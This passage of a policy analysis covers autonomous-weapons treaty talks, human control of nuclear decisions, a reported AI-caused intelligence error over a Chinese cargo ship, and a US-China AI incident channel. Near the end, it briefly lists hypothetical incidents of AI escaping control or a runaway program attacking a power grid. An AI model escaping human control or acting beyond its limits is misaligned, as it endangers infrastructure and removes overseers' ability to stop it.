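The evidence is much stronger for AI that recommends targets. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting, states that Israel and the United States have used such systems in tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran. The American military reportedly aims to make 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. Spending one minute on each would keep 17 officers continuously busy, and spending ten minutes would require 167. People could still check every target, but only if the military assigned enough of them. The CCW talks on autonomous weapons would not cover these systems as long as a person formally approves each strike.

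Militaries have already deployed software that recommends targets or guides a drone to a target. They have also adopted the drones, at least, since Ukraine created a separate branch of its armed forces for them in 2024 and Russia did the same in 2025. The period before deployment is probably ending now for weapons that choose people to attack. Some may already have been fired, but no army is known to depend on them.

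### What American policy requires

The United States has had a written policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012. It allows the weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which need not mean approving every attack. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Some human-supervised defensive weapons are exempt, and the deputy defence secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

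The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023, and its agreement with OpenAI still cited that version in February 2026. Because the directive is an internal policy, it depends heavily on the officials who apply it. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, promised "maximum lethality, not tepid legality" in September 2025, as quoted in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, a commentary from the Canadian research institute CIGI. The department can also rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress, although a 2023 law requires it to tell Congress about changes.

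### What governments want

Most supporters of a treaty want two sets of rules. One would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody could use without breaking the laws of war, and the other would restrict the rest. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* records the positions the governments set out at a preparatory meeting in September 2026. Austria argued that people must always stay in control and that, without a shared rule, each country would interpret existing law in its own way. The ICRC argues for acting early, warning that the risks will be far harder to contain once armies have deployed the weapons widely.

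Russia told the September meeting that international humanitarian law, which governs how armies fight, already applies in full to weapons that use AI. It saw no convincing argument for preventive restrictions. It also argued that these weapons could reduce the harm of war, and that each state should decide for itself how people control them.

The United States also prefers to work from existing law, but it was more willing to discuss the details. It asked for a mandate of several years to clarify how the law applies, with smaller groups for legal and technical questions. It also proposed that states voluntarily tell each other how they follow the law, which it described as a confidence-building measure. It considers human control and judgment useful ways to comply with the law, but not legal requirements. Bruun and colleagues report that Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC think the law does require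 them.

India warned against stigmatising new technology and wanted more time for discussion. It also pointed out that countries face different threats.

Since 2018 China has supported, in principle, a ban on a very narrow class of weapons. In a 2022 paper it proposed prohibiting weapons that are lethal, operate without human involvement from start to finish, cannot be stopped once launched, kill indiscriminately and change their own behaviour by learning. Few commanders would want a weapon they could not stop, so this ban would barely constrain China. In September 2026 China supported the "continuous development of rules" within the CCW, on terms that every member could accept. According to Bot Mutiny, China was more open to a new protocol that November than Russia or the United States.

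### How much the definition mattered

Governments argued for years about what an autonomous weapon is. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on including the word "lethal". Most others wanted to drop it, because keeping it might exempt weapons meant to wound people or destroy buildings. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to cover only weapons that identify, select and attack a target, while others thought that selecting a target already includes identifying it. Each side suspected the other's wording would cover too much or too little. Without "identify", for example, the definition might have included ordinary guided missiles.

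In September 2026 the expert group agreed on a definition, which the United States called an achievement that had "long eluded us". According to the United Nations transcript of the final session, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, explained that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of what its designers intended. That makes it harder to evade than the laser protocol, which covers only weapons "specifically designed" to blind. The group also distinguished between targets that people pick themselves and categories of target that they leave the machine to find. A weapon sent against a particular column of tanks that officers have identified may fall outside the definition, while one sent to look for any tank in the area falls inside it.

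The agreement required concessions. Le Poidevin reported for Reuters that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions, and Austria complained that a few delegations had removed important paragraphs in the last week. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the final report "significantly watered down". Türkiye accepted it only on the understanding that it created no new obligations.

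States settled the definition in September but could not agree in November to negotiate a treaty, so the definition was not the main obstacle. It might become one again, because states can accept a broad definition more easily while it has no legal consequences. A definition based on capability probably covers defensive guns that navies have used for more than 40 years, and those navies would want to reopen the definition if a treaty banned or restricted everything it covered.

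### The night of 20 November

Russia held up the review conference on its first day in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Two years earlier, a similar Russian objection had forced the members' annual meeting to continue informally, as Varella (2024) described in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*.

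Seven countries, with Austria and Brazil among the leaders, wanted to negotiate a treaty within a year. Early in the week, a clear majority supported a slower proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), who works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how delegates weakened that proposal.

| Time | What the draft would have done |
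|---|---|
| Early in the week | Start negotiations on a legally binding protocol |
| Friday afternoon | Start negotiations on a "framework protocol", mostly to restate existing law |
| Friday night | Aim for an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

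Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed. The expert group will work on the text in 2027 and 2028. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that states will decide only afterwards whether to make the text a binding protocol, and any one of them can block that.

The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Under the 2021 mandate, states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", and five years later they agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They have moved from an open list of ideas to a single text with an agreed definition, but have made no progress on whether it will be binding.

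### Consensus voting or military value

Consensus voting is the direct reason states are not negotiating a treaty. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. However, more states supported negotiating than supported a binding agreement. France and Germany were among 50 states that called for a strict negotiating mandate in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), but the Guardian later reported that both preferred a non-binding agreement.

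No state has a veto in the General Assembly, which has approved resolutions on autonomous weapons by large majorities every year since 2023. The vote in its disarmament committee that year was 164 to 5, with 8 abstentions, the United Nations reports. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* gives the 2024 committee result as 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions. The full Assembly voted 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, in December 2025, and 163 states supported the resolution in 2026.

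These resolutions are not binding and have produced little beyond reports and meetings. In May 2025, 96 states attended two days of talks in New York, where they could also discuss police use and the risk of terrorists obtaining the weapons. The resolution that followed called for completing the expert group's work "with a view to future negotiations". The United States and Israel voted against it. On the previous year's resolution, the United States had voted in favour and Israel had abstained.

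A separate series of resolutions deals with military AI more generally. The December 2025 resolution passed 167 to 5 and set up three days of talks in Geneva the following June. The United States had supported the previous year's version but now objected to "creating a global governance regime", as Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Just Security reported that participants in the Geneva talks wanted a single UN forum for the subject but thought the great powers' reluctance would make one hard to create.

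Supporters could also negotiate a treaty outside the United Nations, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions. Some campaigners prefer this to a weak agreement that includes everyone. But the United States and Russia joined neither of those treaties and would probably stay out of this one. India, Japan, South Africa and South Korea want to keep the talks in the CCW, mainly because the major military powers belong to it. A different voting rule would therefore produce a treaty, but probably not one that restrained the countries with the most advanced weapons.

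Military value better explains why those countries use their veto. Russia told the September meeting that the weapons have big advantages. The United States, Russia and Israel, the firmest opponents of binding rules, are also large arms producers, as The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) points out.

Ukraine and China do not fit this explanation well. Ukraine relies on drones as much as any country, and China is developing autonomous weapons quickly, yet both were willing to accept a new protocol in November. Ukraine may have expected rules that its own drones could meet, since a pilot usually chooses the target. Both could also support a protocol without being bound by it, as long as they expected Russia to block it. Their willingness would be more convincing if they repeated it in talks that Russia could not block.

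The opposition also began before the weapons were in wide use. Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures* reports that the two countries objected to making human control a central issue in an early session of the expert group. Both opposed a ban in 2021, before the full-scale war in Ukraine. They were protecting weapons they expected to need, so starting the talks a few years earlier might not have helped. Fielding the weapons has made agreement harder, because a ban would now affect factories, crews and tactics that two armies rely on every day.

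### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

The United States and its partners have also tried agreements without legal force. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers all military AI. Its endorsers promise to conduct legal reviews of new weapons, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, train operators, test systems throughout their life cycle, and keep the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not.

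The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in the same year. Each summit ended with a statement of principles or intended actions.

| Summit | States that endorsed the statement | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 35 of the 85 that attended | No | No |

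The organisers of the 2026 summit in Spain wanted to turn the earlier principles into action, according to The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026). Support fell as the commitments became more practical. Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* lists Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine among the signatories. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that the Chinese delegate promised more communication and practical cooperation, but China did not sign.

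Part of the fall may reflect the change of government in Washington, because the Trump administration rejected the 2026 statement after the Biden administration had endorsed the first two. China's refusal came in 2024, before the new administration took office, so the change of government cannot explain it.

There is little evidence that these agreements have changed what armed forces do. The declaration's main promises resemble rules the Pentagon had already written for itself, so the United States could endorse it without changing much. Smaller countries without such rules may have gained a useful checklist, and the endorsing states set up working groups to compare their practices. But there is no well-documented case of a government delaying, altering or cancelling a weapon because of the declaration or a REAIM summit. Such a case could have gone unreported, because defence ministries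 rarely explain why they changed a design.

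## Human control of nuclear weapons and the US-China channel for AI incidents

In September 2024, China refused to endorse the Seoul summit's statement on military AI, which called for human control over nuclear weapons. Two months later, President Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden agreed on a narrower promise that humans would control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise came early, because as far as outsiders know, no state has yet let AI make that decision.

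### Who decides on nuclear use

At a 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep people involved in every action critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to the warnings and analysis that leaders see before they decide. The United States put the same promise into the first version of its Political Declaration on military AI in February 2023, but removed it before other states began endorsing the declaration that November. Russia's published doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president and does not mention AI.

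When Biden and Xi met in Peru on 16 November 2024, they agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). The agreement covers the decision itself, but not the information behind it or the steps that carry it out. They signed no treaty and set up no way to check compliance.

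Both countries probably gave up little by making the promise, since leaders rarely want to lose control of their most destructive weapons. In the 1980s Soviet engineers built a system called Perimeter to make sure the country could retaliate even if a first strike killed its leaders. Officials would switch it on in a crisis. If it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with Moscow, it gave a few officers in a bunker the power to launch. Soviet planners had considered a version without the officers and rejected it.

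A state with few weapons and a vulnerable leadership may be more tempted to automate nuclear launch, because it might want its enemies to believe that killing its leaders would not prevent retaliation. North Korea passed a law in 2022 under which its forces would strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered their command. This may mean that officers would follow orders given in advance, not that a machine would launch the missiles, but North Korea benefits from the ambiguity.

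In late 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. It urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies stating that these systems would stay under human control and would not start a nuclear attack by themselves. About 115 states voted in favour, fewer than ten voted against, including the United States and Russia, and more than 40 abstained.

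A government could vote against the resolution and still want people to make the decision to use nuclear weapons. The resolution went beyond the 2024 promise by covering the systems around that decision, which nuclear powers keep extremely secret, and by calling for published doctrine. The United States also objected generally to the United Nations setting rules for military AI, as it had made clear when it voted against the broader resolution that year. The vote is therefore better evidence of what the nuclear powers will accept from other states than of what they intend to do with AI.

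### What a human decision leaves open

A president could keep the 2024 commitment to human control of nuclear weapons while relying on AI outputs that nobody has had time to check. For example, one AI system might report incoming missiles, another might estimate where they will land, and a third might recommend a response, which the president then has ten minutes to approve.

People have caught errors at this stage before. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve many more missiles, and he knew the system was new and had faults. An officer whose software had been right for years would have had less reason to doubt its warning.

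AI could also make nuclear decisions safer. General Anthony Cotton, then the head of US Strategic Command, said in October 2024 that AI would help his officers sort through data but must never make decisions for them. If AI finds important signals sooner, leaders have more time to think. Keeping AI out of warning systems would give up this benefit, which is one reason nuclear powers prefer to promise only that humans will control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

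Whether AI helps also depends on how many separate checks remain. The United States looks for confirmation from both satellites and radar before it treats a missile warning as real. If each gave a false alarm on one day in 1,000 and their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on the same day about once in 2,700 years. If a single AI program interpreted both sets of data and misread them for the same reason, they could be wrong together as often as once in three years. In both cases, the officer on duty would see two sources that agree.

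### The Chinese cargo ship

A reported incident from the war between the United States and Iran in spring 2026 suggests how this could happen with conventional forces. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (CNN, 18 September) that the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after receiving a report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

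According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear. The analyst then used AI again to turn this answer into a standard intelligence report, so it looked like any other. Aircraft were already in the air and armed troops were preparing to board when officials examined the evidence more closely and stopped the operation. One source called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

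The story is plausible but not well confirmed. It comes only from CNN, which relied on four unnamed people, and only two of them described the boarding party. The Pentagon and the command involved did not answer CNN's questions. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately comment either. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and nobody has published the ship's name or the intelligence report.

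Many other outlets repeated CNN's account without confirming it independently. The Chinese newspaper Global Times (环球时报) did the same in *CNN爆料：美军被AI误导，险些冲上中国船只……* (2026), which also noted that some Chinese internet users thought the US military was blaming AI for its own analysts' failures. 虎嗅网's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business website, states that, according to the analysis, the cargo was going to Iran. But The Straits Times reported that CNN did not specify the ship's destination.

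The internet users had a point, because the United States has made a similar mistake without AI. In 1993 it accused a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After weeks of confrontation, inspectors searched the ship in Saudi Arabia and found none. If CNN's account is right, AI made this kind of error easier to make and harder to notice, but the analyst also failed to check the result. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the armed forces had no common guidelines for catching them.

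By this account, people took part at every stage. An analyst sent the report, commanders ordered the interception and officials called it off. A rule requiring a human decision would not have stopped the aircraft from taking off. A useful rule would have to require someone to check the original evidence first.

### From Beijing to Washington

American and Chinese officials held one government meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, and then the talks lapsed. After President Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to resume them. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that they had announced few details by July. Concern had grown in both countries since April, when Anthropic released Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyberattack abilities.

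The former officials Chow quotes had competitive as well as cooperative reasons for wanting talks. Jeannette Chu, who had worked on export controls at the American embassy in Beijing, argued that talking would help Washington understand China's progress and vulnerabilities, and perhaps exploit them. China can expect this and try to learn the same things about the United States. Both delegations therefore have a reason to say as little as possible about how their systems fail, which is the intended subject of the talks.

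On 20 September, two days after CNN published its story, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. According to Lonergan, the Americans proposed a dialogue for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) confirms that the two teams discussed AI during trade consultations. The two governments had agreed to the talks in May, so the CNN story could not have started them, though it may have made the subject more urgent.

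Trump and Xi then met in Washington, and each government published its own text of the results on 26 September. Lonergan quotes the American text, and the Chinese commentary quotes the Chinese one.

| | White House text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", or SI | Artificial intelligence |
| Purpose of the dialogue | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
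| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | "A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A communication channel for AI incidents |

The two texts are so close that officials probably negotiated them line by line. The main difference is their term for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's claim that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, but the Chinese text kept the ordinary word. This could matter if one government wants to report an accident involving a simple model and the other argues that "super intelligence" means only the most advanced ones.

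China also published its own account of the leaders' meeting, which Lonergan quotes. According to this account, the two countries would "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", and AI "must be kept under human control". The statement on human control is broader than the 2024 promise because it applies to all AI, but vaguer because it does not name any decision that people must make.

ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports a separate step that may prove more useful for military accidents. According to China's Foreign Ministry, the two sides agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces and communicating during them. The ministry's one-page statement gave few details.

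### What Bessent said after Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the new dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and to set up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents.

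On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, quotes him describing the agreement in three ways that would have very different consequences.

| Bessent's words | What they would require if taken literally |
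|---|---|
| Humans involved "in any military decisions that SI makes" | A person takes part in every decision, including a drone's choice of target |
| SI not "autonomous for major military actions" | AI may act alone in minor actions |
| "No major military operation" launched "without a human being involved" | A person helps to start the operation, and AI may run the rest |

The first version would amount to a ban on autonomous weapons, which the United States almost certainly did not accept. The Pentagon's directive allows them, and American delegates in Geneva were resisting binding rules on them that same day. The last version is the most likely, but it would change little because governments rarely start a major operation without a person deciding to. It would have allowed the war with Iran, in which the United States used AI to help choose thousands of targets.

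The Reuters report quotes no joint text and no Chinese official, though Bessent's phrase "when it says that both sides agree" suggests he had a document in mind. If the two governments publish one, its wording on "major" operations will matter more than his summary. Until then, the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is the firmer commitment because the White House put it in writing and its scope is clear.

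### Whether the dialogue and the channel are working

The dialogue has met at least once if the September talks in New York count. Both governments seem to count them, since their texts refer to the "next" exchange. It is less clear whether the November session took place. Bessent's reported remarks after Shenzhen mention neither an AI session nor the channel, and the leaders' discussion of military AI was not a meeting of experts.

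There is even less evidence that the channel works, and neither government is known to have used it. The Chinese commentary reports that in September the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, described it as still conceptual, and that China's Foreign Ministry referred questions about it to other departments. The Chinese text quoted in the commentary says that both sides agreed to establish a channel, so the commentary goes too far in concluding that China accepted the dialogue but not the channel. But on 17 November EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

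The Treasury is leading the talks for the United States, with the State and Defense Departments less visible. This may make China slower to walk out, because it wants trade talks, whereas it has suspended military dialogues to show its anger. According to the Chinese commentary, the New York talks went ahead less than two weeks after US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models. But trade officials cannot order a ship to stop or explain what a drone was doing, and the trade truce that supports the talks is temporary.

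### Confidence-building or arms control

Lonergan argues that the dialogue and the channel are confidence-building measures (CBMs), not arms control, because they would not slow AI development in either country or change the balance of AI power between them. They also have no means of verification or enforcement.

This is true of the dialogue and the channel, which both countries could use every week while still building whatever they liked. That also helps explain why they could agree to them in a year when Trump was saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, and the channel does not threaten that lead.

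The lack of verification and enforcement is a weaker reason for the distinction, since the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections either. The promise about nuclear decisions is also unverified, but it is a small arms control measure because a state that keeps it cannot let AI launch a nuclear attack. The Shenzhen arrangement, as Bessent describes it, would be another if it turned out to restrict anything that either military wants to do. Lonergan wrote two weeks before the Shenzhen meeting and could not take it into account.

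The US-China channel for AI incidents is useful if it prevents even one misunderstanding, even while both countries build AI weapons as fast as they can. The promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control helps only if it affects what a government builds or orders, and outsiders have almost no way to find out whether it does.

### What is missing

The 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on nuclear accidents is a better model for the new channel than the hotline is. Each country promised to tell the other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and create a risk of war. Each also had to report unidentified objects detected by its warning systems if these could create such a risk. Officers on duty therefore had some idea of when to call. The American and Chinese texts of 2026 do not list which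 incidents to report.

| What is missing | What could go wrong | How an earlier measure dealt with it |
|---|---|---|
| A definition of an incident | Each side decides that its own accidents don't count | The 1971 agreement described which events to report |
| Named contacts | The call reaches someone with no authority, or nobody | The UN's cyber directory lists a diplomat and a technical expert for each state |
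| A deadline for replies | Nobody can tell a slow answer from a refusal | The Vienna Document allows 48 hours |
| Regular tests | The line fails when somebody first needs it | Hotline operators exchanged messages every day |
| A review of past incidents | The same fault happens again | The American and Soviet navies met every year |

Berkowitz points out that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each government would tell the other. The Chinese commentary cites examples from the American press, including AI that escapes control, attacks on critical infrastructure and accidents involving nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. It also raises the question of who would decide that an incident had crossed the threshold. If Washington alone decided, Beijing might see the channel as a way for Washington to demand explanations.

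The two governments may not fear the same accidents. Lonergan notes that China considers AI a risk to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security. China might therefore regard a foreign model that helps people get around censorship as a serious incident, while the United States would not. The two governments would find it easier to agree on a short list of accidents that both fear, such as a runaway program attacking a power grid, than on a general definition of an AI incident.

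The reported near-boarding of the cargo ship would be a hard case for almost any definition of an AI incident. During the operation, American commanders thought they had found a shipment of nuclear parts, so they did not know they had an AI incident. Calling Beijing might also have warned the smugglers. By the time the commanders discovered the error, the danger had passed and they had good reasons to keep quiet. The channel could have helped if troops had boarded the ship and found nothing, because the United States could have explained the mistake quickly. To learn from incidents that end without harm, the two countries would have to agree to report near misses, which neither has offered to do.

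A US-China channel for AI incidents can carry warnings without verification. If China reports that one of its models is attacking foreign networks, American engineers can look for the attack themselves. A promise to keep nuclear decisions under human control is much harder to check. An inspector would have to see how warnings reach a leader and how orders reach the missiles, which are among any government's most closely guarded secrets. Even that might not be enough, because seeing an officer at a console does not show whether the officer is free to disagree with the software.

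Governments could still make the promise more specific without opening their command systems to inspection. Each could state publicly that no AI system may transmit a launch order, and that people will check the original sensor data before advising a leader to launch. The second statement would restore part of what the word "informing" covered in 2022. A rival could not verify either statement, but officers could cite a written rule if a superior asked them to skip the check.
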